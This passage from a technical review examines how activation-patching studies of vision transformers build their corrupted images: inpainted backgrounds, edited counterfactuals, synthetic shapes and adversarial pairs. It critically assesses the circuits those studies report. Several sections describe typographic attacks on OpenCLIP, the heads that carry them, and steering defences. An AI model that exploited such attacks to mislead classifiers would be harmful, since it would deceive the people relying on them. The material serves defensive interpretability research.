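Nobody knows the true distribution of fills, so a generative model approximates it. Suppose the model usually fills the hole where the zebra stood with grass, sometimes with a bush and occasionally with another zebra. The average weights each fill by its probability, so the result doesn't depend on any one fill alone. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can only be as good as the generative model.

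They mostly searched for the smallest region that preserves the classifier's answer when the inpainter fills in everything else. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, criticised this choice because the inpainter must generate a whole background from the object alone, which its training did not prepare it for. In bird photographs, it added feathers and beaks to the scenery. When Agarwal and Nguyen instead removed the bird and kept the background, which is also what circuit studies need to do, the results were realistic.

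To find out how much evidence survives, Agarwal and Nguyen filled the bird's outline in 1,000 photographs and counted how often Inception-v3, a convolutional classifier, still chose the right class:

| Content of the bird's outline | Classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Original bird | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted scenery | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Noise removed more evidence than inpainting, though it produced a much stranger picture. A blind guess among ImageNet's thousand classes would be right 0.1% of the time, so 8.9% is still far above chance. Some birds may have left traces outside the mask, and the background, such as a pond with reeds, may have helped the model identify others. The figures do not separate these two explanations. The difference matters for patching because the corruption has failed if traces of the bird remain, but inpainting is supposed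 to preserve the pond.

The case for inpainting is stronger on naturalness. When Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME with grey fills on a ResNet-50, about 20.5% of the altered images received one of three labels: jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-woods, a mushroom. With inpainted fills, the labels were spread almost evenly. Agarwal and Nguyen also slid a square over areas outside the object's bounding box, where it should have had little effect. The probability of the correct class changed by an average of 0.09 with a grey square and 0.04 with an inpainted one. The benefit of inpainting may be smaller for vision transformers, which Jain and colleagues found less sensitive to masks.

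### The ForAug image pairs

Żukowska and colleagues took their image pairs from *ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025), a resource designed to train classifiers that rely less on backgrounds. *ForAug* cuts objects out of ImageNet photographs, inpaints the holes, and pastes the objects onto other backgrounds. A circuit study can use the original photograph as the clean image and its inpainted background as the corrupted one.

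The masks come from Grounded SAM, a segmentation system that accepts text prompts. Nauen and colleagues prompt it with the class and a broader category, such as "sorrel" and "horse", then try more general categories to get up to three candidate masks. An object-removal model, either LaMa or Attentive Eraser, fills each hole. An ensemble of six classifiers then helps to choose among the candidates:

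score = log(mean p(class | object on grey)) + log(1 − mean p(class | filled background)) + size term

The size term discourages very large masks. The second term mildly penalises backgrounds that still suggest the class. If the classifiers give "zebra" a probability of 30% on the background instead of 5%, the score falls by about 0.3, the same as if the probability for the cut-out zebra dropped from 90% to 66%. A background with some zebra left in it can therefore get the highest score, especially with at most three candidates.

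On average, 91.0% of a mask's area lies inside ImageNet's bounding box for the object. This measure doesn't detect missing parts, since a mask that covered only the zebra's torso would score 100%. The area shared by the box around the mask and ImageNet's box is 76.1% of their combined area, so the fit is good but inexact. Even a perfect mask would leave the zebra's shadow on the ground.

Nauen and colleagues discard backgrounds that are at least 80% inpainted, about a tenth of the total, because they tend to look synthetic. Photographs in which the animal nearly fills the frame therefore have no corrupted version, but a background that is 70% inpainted is kept.

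ForAug keeps one background per photograph, whereas Chang and colleagues average over many fills. Using many photographs evens out random errors, such as a stray bush in one fill, but not the inpainter's systematic errors. If LaMa tends to make grass too smooth, most of the corrupted images will have this flaw, and components that respond to fine texture will appear to matter for recognizing zebras.

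### How Vi-CD prunes the network

Żukowska and colleagues call their search Visual Circuit Discovery, or Vi-CD. It adapts ACDC, a method of finding circuits in language models introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Both searches start from the whole network and test its edges one by one, discarding the unnecessary ones.

The experimenters first run the clean image x and the corrupted image x̃. Let r_u stand for what component u adds to the residual stream, and let i be 1 for an edge inside the candidate circuit and 0 for one outside it. A later component v then receives

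input to v = Σ [ i · r_u(x) + (1 − i) · r_u(x̃) ], summed over all components u that feed v

An edge in the circuit carries its contribution from the clean run, while an edge outside it carries its contribution from the corrupted run. Suppose three components send v the values 3, 1 and 2 in the clean run and 1, 1 and 0 in the corrupted run. With all three edges in the circuit, v receives 6. If only the first edge remains in the circuit, v receives 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. Removing the second edge makes no difference because its contribution is the same in both runs.

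The formula has no index for token position, so an edge is either clean or corrupted for the whole image. Such a circuit can show that a head in layer 4 affects the MLP in layer 7, but not whether the information came from the zebra tokens or the grass tokens.

To keep the graph small, Vi-CD gives each attention block one shared attention-input node instead of giving each of its twelve heads a separate edge from every earlier component. All the heads in a block therefore receive the same mixture of clean and corrupted contributions, but each still has its own outgoing edges. Under these rules, a base-sized vision transformer has 2,041 edges, compared with 11,611 if every head had a separate input. Żukowska and colleagues describe the reduction as roughly a factor of the number of heads, which is right for the edges that end in attention, but the reduction over the whole graph is about sixfold.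 Because the input is shared, the search cannot find a circuit in which one head depends on the clean signal from an earlier component and the other heads in its block do not.

The search removes an edge if doing so costs less than a threshold δ in what Żukowska and colleagues call the target logit difference. This appears to be the change in the logit of the correct class alone. If so, it will also count components that raise "zebra" and "horse" equally. (An appendix words the rule the other way round, keeping edges below the threshold, but only the version in the main text would retain the important ones.)

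They set δ separately for each class so that the circuit kept more than 80% of the model's performance with as few edges as possible. Because they chose δ partly to meet the 80% threshold, the number of edges the circuit needed is more informative than the fact that it met the threshold.

### Sparse circuits and what they share

Żukowska and colleagues tested a ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels and the ViT-B/32 version of OpenCLIP. OpenCLIP is trained to match images with captions, and it classifies an image by comparing it with the class names. For each circuit they used 128 photographs of one class, all of which the intact model classified correctly.

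On ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges (about 200 on the count above) gave nearly perfect accuracy on the target class. The comparison methods were random pruning and two faster methods from language research. EAP estimates every edge's effect from a single gradient, and EAP-IG averages gradients at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. EAP did little better than random pruning on ViT-B. EAP-IG did better, but its circuits needed about ten times as many edges as Vi-CD's for similar accuracy. Finding Vi-CD's smaller circuits takes much more computing time, because the method has to patch every edge at least once.

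Accuracy on the target class alone is a lenient test, because a circuit that labelled every animal a zebra would pass it. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by merging the circuits for two classes and testing the merged circuit on images of both, with all of ImageNet's classes as possible answers. They report that merged circuits can tell the two classes apart without further training.

Circuits for related classes overlap more than those for unrelated ones. The Pembroke corgi's circuit resembles the Cardigan corgi's, and the revolver's circuit is closest to those of other guns. When Żukowska and colleagues searched for a circuit that distinguishes two given classes, most of its edges also appeared in the separate circuits for both. Their method accounts for part of this overlap, since they compared against every edge found in any of the repeated runs for each class. Still, a "zebra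 circuit" apparently contains many edges that the model also uses for other objects, possibly including those it uses to separate objects from scenery.

### Circuits for misleading text

OpenCLIP can recognize written words in images, which makes it vulnerable to typographic attacks. If "orange" is written across a photograph of a dog, the model may classify the image as an orange. Żukowska and colleagues searched for the circuit behind this mistake using image pairs that need no inpainting. The image with the word counts as clean, because it produces the behaviour under study, and the same photograph without the word counts as corrupted. The two images differ only in the pixels under the letters, so they are much closer to a minimal pair than a photograph of an animal and a copy with the animal inpainted out.

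They then tried to correct the mistake by steering, which means changing activations while the model runs. For each component in the circuit, they averaged the difference between its normalised activations with and without the word. This gives a direction v that represents the word's influence. They then subtracted part of that direction from the component's output h:

steered output = h − α · max(0, h·v / |v|²) · v

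The strength α controls how much they subtract, and the maximum leaves outputs that point away from v unchanged. Each cell in the table shows the value before and after steering, averaged over 13 attack words.

| Placement of text | Attack succeeds | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 57.0% → 55.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 34.7% → 49.1% |
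| Along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 57.1% → 49.9% | 34.4% → 45.0% |

Żukowska and colleagues chose α to reduce attacks by 90%, so the large reductions in the first column follow from that choice. The more important finding is that accuracy on unaltered images fell only slightly, except for text along the border, where it fell by seven points.

The matched random controls make the result more convincing. Applying the same procedure to an equal number of random edges harmed accuracy about as much as steering the circuit did, but reduced attacks much less, and less consistently. With random edges from outside the circuit, attacks mostly continued, and strong steering up to the middle layers made them more frequent. The circuit therefore contains edges that matter specifically for the attack. Because the pairs differ only in the added text, this success is weak evidence of how well inpainting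 works.

A second experiment tested steering along the class circuits for assault rifle, revolver and rifle on the RoCOCO benchmark. In this benchmark, a model has to find the right caption for a photograph among candidates, some of which contain inserted words for danger. Without steering, OpenCLIP wrongly ranked such captions among its top results for 11.68% of harmless photographs. Steering along the weapon circuits at α = 0.4 lowered this to between 4.86% and 5.69%, compared with about 9% for steering along the same number of random edges.

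Random edges produced around two-fifths of the improvement, and the choice of circuit accounts for the rest. Both random edges and the weapon circuits slightly raised the share of photographs for which the correct caption ranked first, so this benefit isn't specific to the circuits. The remaining gap of about four percentage points is good evidence that the weapon circuits concentrate information about weapons. It doesn't show that these circuits contain everything the model uses to recognise a weapon, or that another way of making the corrupted images would have selected the same edges.

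### What the shared background hides

In the worked example, cutting the edge that delivered 1 in both runs changed nothing. The same is true of any edge that carries only information about the grass, because the clean and corrupted photographs show the same grass. Vi-CD prunes such an edge no matter how heavily the classifier relies on it. Żukowska and colleagues want this outcome, since it steers the search towards the object and away from what they call background artefacts. But because the experimental design keeps context out of their circuits, its absence can't be evidence that the model ignores context.

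The omission could be serious for some classes. Chang and colleagues looked for the pixels that kept a classifier confident in "tench", a kind of fish, and their method highlighted the net around the fish. Tench is also one of the classes for which Żukowska and colleagues extracted circuits. If their models use the net as well, inpainting removes the fish but leaves the net in both images, so the extracted circuit omits the edges that carry information about the net.

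Classifiers depend on background cues. Nauen and colleagues found that standard models, including vision transformers, lose accuracy when an object appears on an unrelated background. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) reports that a vision transformer handles changed backgrounds better than BiT, a convolutional network. The problem may therefore be smaller for ViT-B than for older classifiers, but it doesn't disappear.

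The shared background also affects how to interpret "fewer than 10% of edges". Edges outside the circuit still carry activations from the corrupted photograph, which contains the same savannah, light and layout, so the circuit only has to supply the information that the zebra adds. If the corrupted image had been pure noise, the circuit would also have had to supply whatever background information the classifier uses, and would probably have needed more edges. The reported sparsity therefore depends on both the model and the corruption.

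ForAug already contains the material for the opposite experiment, in which a researcher would keep the zebra and change the background. The search would then prune edges that carry information only about the animal and keep those that carry information about its surroundings. Edges that appear in this second circuit but not in the first might process context.

A search for a segmentation circuit faces a different difficulty, because inpainting removes more than the object's boundary. Removing the zebra does remove the boundary between animal and grass, so components that mark it will have an effect to restore. This makes inpainting more suitable than replacing the zebra with a horse, as researchers have done with other objects in BLIP. But the stripes, the mane and the class itself also disappear. The circuit will therefore include components for all of these, and the results won't show which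 ones group image patches into objects.

### Traces and inventions in the fill

Żukowska and colleagues state that their procedure minimises out-of-distribution artefacts, so that a loss of performance reflects the missing object. Agarwal and Nguyen's results make this plausible, at least compared with grey fills. However, they tested an older inpainter on convolutional networks and measured pixel importance. Picard and colleagues included a vision transformer in their tests, and their results for generative infill were less favourable.

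Suppose the mask misses the zebra's tail. The corrupted run still contains some evidence for "zebra", so the difference between the runs shrinks. Components that process tails or stripes will seem less important than they are, and the search may prune them. If the inpainter instead paints a boulder into the hole, cutting an edge both removes information about the zebra and inserts information about a boulder. The new information may lower the zebra logit by interfering with the model's computation, so the search can keep an edge in the circuit because cutting it causes this interference.

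The experiments do not show how often either problem occurs. Żukowska and colleagues compared two pruning criteria at 15 thresholds each, the target logit difference and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the change in the whole distribution of class probabilities. But they did not repeat the search for class circuits with grey, blurred or differently inpainted photographs, so their claim about artefacts is untested.

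As with masks, a useful control would be to inpaint an equally large area of empty grass and see which edges still seem to matter. Running the search once with LaMa's fills and once with Attentive Eraser's would also show how many edges depend on the choice of inpainter.

### Why repeated searches disagree

Żukowska and colleagues extracted 20 circuits for each class, each from a different sample of 128 photographs. Two circuits for the same class had an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8, measured as the number of shared edges divided by the number that appear in either circuit. Two circuits of 200 edges each would therefore share 150 to 178. Across runs for the same class, 34.5% of edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs, presumably counting only edges that appeared at least once. Edges that start at attention heads were markedly less stable than other edges in both models.

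Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy in the model. In their view, the model has several partly overlapping routes to the same answer, and each search finds one of them. They suggest that circuit discovery produces a distribution of plausible circuits instead of a single true one.

ACDC's known behaviour supports part of this explanation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* tests it on a small artificial model in which either of two inputs, x and y, is enough to produce the output:

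output = 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y)

When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, and it stays at 1 when the search removes x. Removing y as well would change the output to 0, so the search keeps y. The search therefore finds only one of two equally good routes, whichever it tests second.

But a search that tests edges in a fixed order would discard x every time, so redundancy alone does not explain why repeated searches disagree. Something must also change the choice between searches. Say δ is 0.05, and removing a certain edge has a measured effect of 0.04 on one sample of photographs and 0.06 on another. The search cuts the edge on the first sample and has to keep its backup, but on the second it keeps the edge and can discard the backup. Later decisions depend on this one, so a small difference between samples can lead to two visibly different circuits.

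Żukowska and colleagues describe much the same process in an appendix, where they blame "stochasticity in the mining procedure". This is close to the rival reading, that the circuits differ because the search is noisy. They found that overlap rose steadily as they increased the sample from 8 to 128 photographs. Using sixteen times as many photographs cuts the sampling error of an average to a quarter, so we would expect this rise if noise caused a good part of the disagreement. Noise can't explain everything the search finds, since circuits for the same class resemble each other more than circuits for different classes. The instability of attention edges fits both readings. Twelve heads in a layer offer more chances for redundancy than a single MLP, but each head may also have a smaller effect, closer to the threshold.

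Running the model with only the stable core of edges would help distinguish the two readings. If the unstable edges are mostly accidents of sampling, the core should perform almost as well as a full circuit. If they are alternative routes, the core should fail, and adding the unstable edges from any one run should restore performance.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran a similar test on language models. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task in which the model continues a sequence it has seen before. The task stayed the same, but the words came from different frequency bands, from common to rare. Edges found in only one band also helped in the others, although the circuits looked specialised for their band. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.

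Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that redundancy and the greedy search together lead the search to pick from a set of interchangeable circuits. The shared core includes any route that most searches happened to select, so the 99% doesn't rule out redundancy, but it does mean that the remaining edges added very little. The researchers recommend repeating the search and keeping only the edges that most runs select. Stability certificates, which exist for neuron-based circuits, guarantee that small changes to the dataset will not change which neurons are in a circuit. Neither remedy addresses the shared background or the inpainter's biases, because an error that recurs in every corrupted photograph will produce edges that recur in every run.

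## Counterfactual images that change one thing

A counterfactual image changes a property of the original image to another value instead of deleting it. For example, a zebra becomes a horse, a red square turns blue, or a picture of two objects becomes a picture of one. Because the corrupted image still shows something definite, it can stay close to the model's training images. It also provides the wrong answer used to compute the logit difference.

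The replacement also determines which components the experiment can find, because patching misses any component whose activation is the same in both runs. Suppose one head signals that an object is present and another carries the object's colour. If the experimenter deletes a red square, the outputs of both heads change, and restoring either one may help recover the model's original output. If the experimenter turns the square blue instead, only the colour head's output changes, so patching finds only that head. Changing one property therefore narrows the search to components that carry the value of that property.

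### Counting shapes on a grid

Huang and Chang ran a tightly controlled counting experiment. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/32, which has image patches 32 pixels wide, to answer with a count from 1 to 10. Their 1,000 images, 100 for each count, contain black squares that fill one patch and black rectangles that fill three. The model eventually gave the correct count for every training and test image.

Using two shapes was a good choice because three black image patches can be one rectangle or three squares, so the model can't get the count from the total black area. It has to treat a rectangle's three patches as one object, or use a shortcut with the same result, such as counting only the left end of each shape.

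In the basic pair, the clean image holds a square and a rectangle, and the corrupted image holds only the square. Removing the rectangle deletes an object, but the property under study is the count, which changes from 2 to 1. Huang and Chang ran six patching experiments at every layer and measured the logit for "2" minus the logit for "1":

| Tokens patched | Direction | Answer | Layers where it worked |
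|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | clean into corrupted | 1 → 2 | early |
| Empty space in its place | corrupted into clean | 2 → 1 | early |
| Square | clean into corrupted | 1 → 2 | middle |
| Square | corrupted into clean | 2 → 1 | middle |
| Class token | clean into corrupted | 1 → 2 | last |
| Class token | corrupted into clean | 2 → 1 | last |

In the early layers, a token mostly describes its own image patch, so moving it adds or removes an object. By the middle layers, the square's token also carries some information about the count.

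Tests on images with more objects show that the information in the middle layers is rough. In one test, the clean image held a rectangle and three squares, and the corrupted image held only the rectangle. Restoring the rectangle's tokens raised the answer from 1 to 2 in layers 6 to 8 (numbered from 0). Restoring one square as well gave 3 in layers 6 and 7, but only 2 in layer 8 and 1 from layer 9 on. Restoring the rectangle and any two squares never gave the correct answer, 4. In another test, the corrupted image lacked only the rectangle, and restoring the two remaining squares raised the answer from 2 to the correct 3.

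Huang and Chang conclude that the object tokens hold an inaccurate count. The patching may also contribute to the errors, because it combines tokens from a picture of four objects with tokens from a picture of one. No real image would produce that state, and an answer of 2 or 3 could be a mix of the two counts. The pattern held for all 20 pairs they tried, but they used the same trained model for every pair.

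### Information that is present but unused

Huang and Chang also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the count from a single token's activation. A probe can show that information is recoverable from the activation, but patching is needed to test whether the model's answer depends on that information.

Probing and patching gave conflicting results. In the middle layers, probes on the object tokens were inaccurate, but patching those tokens changed the answer. In the final layers, the probes exceeded 90% accuracy, but patching the same tokens had no effect. Probes on the class token passed 90% accuracy in the middle layers, well before the layers where patching it could change the answer.

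The object tokens give solid evidence that information can be decodable without being used, partly because the architecture guarantees it. After the last attention block, these tokens can't affect the output, even if they encode the count perfectly. The evidence from the class token is less clear. Later heads keep adding information to it from the unpatched tokens, so the model may use a restored count of 2 and still answer 1 because the later contributions outweigh it.

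The opposite claim, that the model uses information a probe can't decode, is weaker. The probe had to choose among ten counts, while patching only had to change the answer from 1 to 2. If a token encoded only "there are several objects", the probe would do badly, but patching that token would still change the answer. A probe trained only to separate 1 from 2 would make the comparison fairer. A nonlinear probe might also recover information that a linear one misses.

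### Comparing two shapes

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) changed one property of an object at a time. They fine-tuned vision transformers to judge whether two objects match in both shape and colour. The objects came in 16 shapes and 16 colours, and each lay inside either one large image patch or exactly four smaller ones. If two objects differ only in colour, changing one object's colour to match the other's changes the right answer from "different" to "same".

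They also used distributed alignment search to replace only part of each activation. This method learns a set of directions in the residual stream that should carry one property, such as colour. The experimenter copies the activation's values along those directions from one image to another and leaves the rest unchanged. If the directions carry only colour, the model should answer as if only the colour had changed.

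The swaps worked for colour and shape separately in the first few layers of a transformer from CLIP, the OpenAI model on which OpenCLIP is based. From layer 5 on, they did no better than chance. The model therefore seems to store the two properties separately at first, then stop using the object tokens for them.

The search picks directions that make the swap succeed, so it might find ones that the model doesn't normally use, and success alone is weak evidence. Lepori and colleagues ran a control experiment and also inserted invented values along the learned directions. The model compared sums of two real representations well and averages of them fairly well. It had little success with values sampled one dimension at a time and none with random vectors. So the comparison extends beyond the objects in the training images, but not to arbitrary inputs.

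In a harder task, the model saw two pairs of objects and had to judge whether both pairs had the same relation. Lepori and colleagues trained a probe to read "same" or "different" for each pair, then added the probe's "different" direction to the tokens of a matching pair. This reliably changed the model's answer at layer 5 but failed in later layers, although the probe stayed as accurate. As a control, they added the direction for the relation the pair already had, which changed little. The counting model also contained decodable information that it did not use.

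Attention followed a similar progression. In most heads in the first half of the CLIP model, tokens in an object attended to tokens in the same object. From about layer 6, they attended mainly to other objects or the background. The images don't test whether the early heads detect object boundaries, because the objects are small, compact and uniform in colour. A head that attends to nearby tokens of similar colour would produce the same pattern.

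### One head and one photograph

Experiments on photographs are usually less controlled. Joseph demonstrated Prisma, a software library for interpreting vision transformers, on a picture containing both a tabby cat and a Border collie. The model classified it as "tabby cat". Patching the class-token output of just one head, head 4 in layer 11 (the last of twelve layers, counting from 0), changed the classification to "Border collie". According to Joseph, the head gathers information about the cat's ears and face from the image patches.

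A changed label is a crude measure of an effect. If the logits are 10.2 for the cat and 10.0 for the collie, any patch that lowers only the cat logit by 0.3 will change the answer. The two logits may well be close in a picture with both animals, so a head with a modest effect could be enough to change the label. Comparing the change in the logit difference across all 144 heads would show whether this one is unusual. Joseph also chose the head because it changed the answer, and the best of 144 heads will tend to look impressive on any one image.

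A single image also can't show what the head does in general. It might separate cats from dogs, favour whichever animal's face is easier to see, or respond to something peculiar to this picture. Other pictures of cats and dogs would help distinguish these explanations, and a picture of a cat beside a banana would show whether the head matters when there is no dog. Joseph lists the head's behaviour on other cat-and-dog images and the full circuit as open questions.

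Because the head is in the last layer, the result also doesn't show where the model recognises the cat. In Joseph's layer-by-layer analysis, the model begins to distinguish the two animals from a banana at the eighth layer.

### The same task in pictures and in words

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three vision-language models five tasks, each in matching picture and text versions. One task was to count the bananas in an image or the word "banana" in a list. The others covered arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene.

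The pictures and texts match closely, but the clean and corrupted inputs don't. For each question, the corrupted input was a randomly chosen question from the same task with a different answer. Two counting pictures may therefore show different objects in different places. This choice keeps the task and prompt format constant but changes nearly everything else. A component can rank highly because it carries the count, or because it carries the objects' identity or position and the answer depends on that.

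Nikankin and colleagues ranked attention heads and individual MLP neurons with a gradient-based approximation to patching, then kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%. Faithfulness here is the share of the full model's logit difference that remains when every component outside the circuit receives its activation from the corrupted run. On average, the circuits contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for pictures. The researchers attribute the difference to the larger number of tokens in a picture, since they count a component separately at each position. Two random pictures also differ in more ways than two texts do, which may contribute.

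The picture and text circuits shared few components, even after a correction for the overlap between random circuits of the same sizes:

| Part of the input | Corrected overlap |
|---|---|
| Picture or text data | close to 0% |
| Question | 12% on average |
| Last token, which produces the answer | 38% on average |

Nikankin and colleagues then swapped parts of the circuits between the two versions. Swapping the parts that process the question or produce the answer had little effect on faithfulness, but swapping the parts that process the data lowered it to the level of random components. Two sets of components can do nearly the same job even when they overlap by only 12%, so low overlap is poor evidence that two circuits work differently. All of these circuits lie in the language model, and the study does not explain how the image encoder separates one banana from another.

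### Words pasted onto photographs

Pasting a word onto a photograph changes very little of the image and is easy to automate, and the researcher knows exactly which image patches changed. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) used this method to find the attention heads responsible for OpenCLIP's vulnerability to typographic attacks. Vi-CD found circuits for the same vulnerability.

They pasted text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs that originally contained little writing. For each head, they measured what share of the class token's attention to the image went to the text. A few heads stood out, all in the second half of the model. Probes for the pasted word became accurate only after these heads, whereas probes for the object improved gradually through the layers.

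A head can attend to a region without affecting the answer, so Hufe and colleagues also intervened. They went down the ranking of heads and set each head's contribution to the class token to zero. They kept the ablation if accuracy on images with pasted words rose and accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point. The final circuits contained at most 10.1% of the heads. In a second test, they changed how much the class token attended to itself instead of to the image in these heads. The attack weakened when the class token attended more to itself and strengthened when it attended less. This graded effect in both directions is good evidence that the heads carry information about the word to the class token.

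The procedure selects heads that improve accuracy on synthetic attacks, so improvements on those images partly result from the selection itself. Results on real photographs of objects with written labels are more informative. Across five model sizes, accuracy on two sets of such photographs rose by 12 to 17 points (RTA-100) and 9 to 31 points (Disentangling), so the heads found with pasted text also matter for real writing. But the defence protects only the class token, and Hufe and colleagues warn that models such as LLaVA also use the other image tokens, which may still contain information about the word.

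*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes two more ways to search for such heads. Both first split each head's output into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The first method pastes words onto images and measures how much the image patches containing the text contribute to each feature. The second, the clarity score, needs no pasted words. It measures the similarity among the images that activate a feature most strongly. The images for a written-word feature are less alike than those for a duck feature, because they have little in common except their text.

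The table gives the percentage of objects identified correctly, averaged over five models. The row for Hufe and colleagues uses the figures they reported, which they obtained with a larger data budget. These figures are higher than the matched figures Liu and colleagues also give on the three attack collections, and slightly lower on ordinary images.

| How the researchers chose the heads | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
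|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Attention to pasted text (Hufe and colleagues) | 81.0 | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 |
| Contribution of pasted text (Liu and colleagues) | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 |
| Clarity score (Liu and colleagues) | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |

The clarity score works about as well without any pasted text, and in the late layers it identifies largely the same text-reading heads as the first method, so the heads are unlikely to be an artefact of the pasted words. Few other image circuits have been independently confirmed in this way.

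Adding the word "orange" to a photograph introduces both lettering and the meaning of the word, so a head that changes between the two images may respond to any lettering or carry that particular word. Replacing "orange" with "banana" in the same font and position would keep the lettering and change only the word, so a head that responds to any lettering would not change.

### Photographs altered by image editors

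Generative image editors can now make comparable changes to the objects themselves. *V-SEAM* (2025) alters attributes, objects or relations in photographs before patching. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses editors such as FLUX.2 and Gemini Image to make changes like turning seagulls into pigeons. Editors can also change parts of the picture they should leave alone, so the method includes an automatic check. A detector and a segmentation model mark the region the instruction concerns, and the edit passes only if enough has changed inside the region and very little outside it. This catches an altered background, but not an unintended change within the object, such as a pigeon that is larger or more brightly lit than the seagull it replaced.

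*From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* uses edited image pairs with a marked region to trace how vision-language models judge images. Patching the edited region's tokens in early layers restored much, but usually not all, of the original verdict. Patching the final token restored nearly all of it, but only in late layers. The shift from the region's tokens to the final token came at layer 44 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, layer 18 in InternVL3-8B and layer 26 in Gemma-3-12B. When the pairs differed in text instead of image, the shift came at the same layer or one layer later. The counting experiment showed a similar shift from local tokens to a summary token.

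The region's effect had almost vanished before the final token's effect became strong, so in the layers between, neither was enough to restore the verdict. There, the information may lie in other tokens, as it did in the counting model when an unaltered shape carried part of the count, or be divided among many of them.

Patching every token at once does little to show where a model resolves a conflict between the colour in an image and the object's usual colour. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) pairs images of objects in unusual colours with images of them in standard colours. It replaces the states of the whole sequence at one layer with those from the standard image, and the models' answers switch from the colour in the picture to the standard one. But when every token's state comes from the other run, the later layers repeat that run's computation, so the switch would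 happen at almost any layer.

Even with the same kind of edit, the result depends on the question. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) removes the target object from an image and restores one head at a time, using up to 50 pairs for each model. The heads that mattered for locating the object were largely different from those that mattered for its spatial relation to something else. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses the same image in both runs and changes the prompt, which tells the model to answer either from the picture or from prior knowledge. The experiment therefore finds components that help decide which source the answer comes from, not those that process the object in the same way under both prompts.

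Some editing methods, called visual counterfactual explanations, use the classifier itself to find the smallest meaningful change that alters its prediction. In *MaskDiME*, Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) say that earlier methods based on diffusion models are slow and don't confine their edits precisely. Their method focuses on the regions that matter for the decision and runs over 30 times faster than the method they compare it with. Using the classifier this way is a drawback for circuit research, because the edit may exploit a quirk of the classifier as well as change the intended property, so the patching results may describe the quirk.

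### Adversarial pairs

Adversarial examples are an extreme kind of counterfactual image, with tiny, carefully computed changes that people can hardly see but that make a classifier confidently wrong. A photograph and its adversarial copy are an almost perfect minimal pair at the pixel level, with the same object, outline and background, but their activations end up far apart inside the network.

In the student report *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, Rathi and Yu tested pairs of original and adversarial photographs on GoogLeNet, a convolutional classifier. They altered each photograph in ten small steps towards a randomly chosen wrong class and limited how far any pixel could change. GoogLeNet classified one altered photograph of a sombrero as a "magnetic compass" with 100% confidence. Rathi and Yu then restored one convolutional filter at a time to its activation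 on the original photograph.

For each photograph, one filter had a much larger effect than the rest, with a recovery about 0.2 above the average filter's. But across the 256 photographs, 184 different filters ranked first. A circuit search using a version of ACDC gave similar results. Most circuits had two or three filters, none had more than eleven, and the circuits differed from one photograph to the next. Rathi and Yu found no general "adversarial" component.

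All but two of the 256 top filters were in the second half of the network. Rathi and Yu take this to mean that GoogLeNet processes the clean and adversarial images similarly in its early layers. However, the altered pixels are the only source of the wrong answer, so the early activations must also differ. The difference is probably spread over many filters at first, so restoring any one of them has little effect. Patching one filter at a time finds where the difference has become concentrated, which may be far from where it began.

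Adversarial pairs are useful for studying attacks but are poor evidence about ordinary vision. Turning a red square blue changes a property that people can name, so a component that responds to the change probably has something to do with colour. Adversarial noise changes no such property, so a filter that restores the prediction "sombrero" might process hats in normal photographs, or it might only be the one that the noise disrupted most. Patching needs pairs that differ in one meaningful property, and a small difference in pixels doesn't guarantee that.

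### What tight control costs

The counting and shape experiments are easy to interpret because each token belongs either to an object or to the background. This is no longer true when objects are not aligned with the patch grid. If a square that fills one 32-pixel patch moves eight pixels to the right, a quarter of it falls in the next patch. Both tokens then contain object and background, so patching either one transfers some of each.

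Changing positions causes a similar problem. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* mirrors photographs, so the token that held the dog's head in the clean image may hold a tree in the corrupted one. Copying a token to the same position in the other image then transfers different scene content along with the left-right information. Patching only the last token of the prompt avoids this. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) does so with two-object scenes and identifies some heads that compute an object's position and others that use that position to retrieve the object's features. But patching the last token only shows how the language model uses the image, not how the encoder divided it into objects.

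It is also unclear whether results from artificial scenes apply to photographs. Huang and Chang trained their model for 250 epochs on about 750 pictures of black shapes, and the mechanism they found may be a product of that training. Lepori and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on scenes rendered in Blender, a 3D graphics program, with realistic lighting, backgrounds and depth of field, and found the same shift from attention within objects to attention between them. This is encouraging, but the repeated analysis covered attention patterns, not the interventions on shape and colour. The typographic heads have the best support, because researchers found them with artificial text and then tested them on photographs of real writing.

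Correlated properties are a problem again in photographs, since turning a cat into a dog also changes the fur and often the size of the animal. Nikankin and colleagues discarded pictures of basketball players holding a basketball, because the models could have answered from the ball without recognising the player. A useful control for edited pairs would be a second edit, such as turning a tabby cat into a ginger cat in the same place. Components that respond as strongly to this change as to the change from cat to dog are probably responding to the fur.

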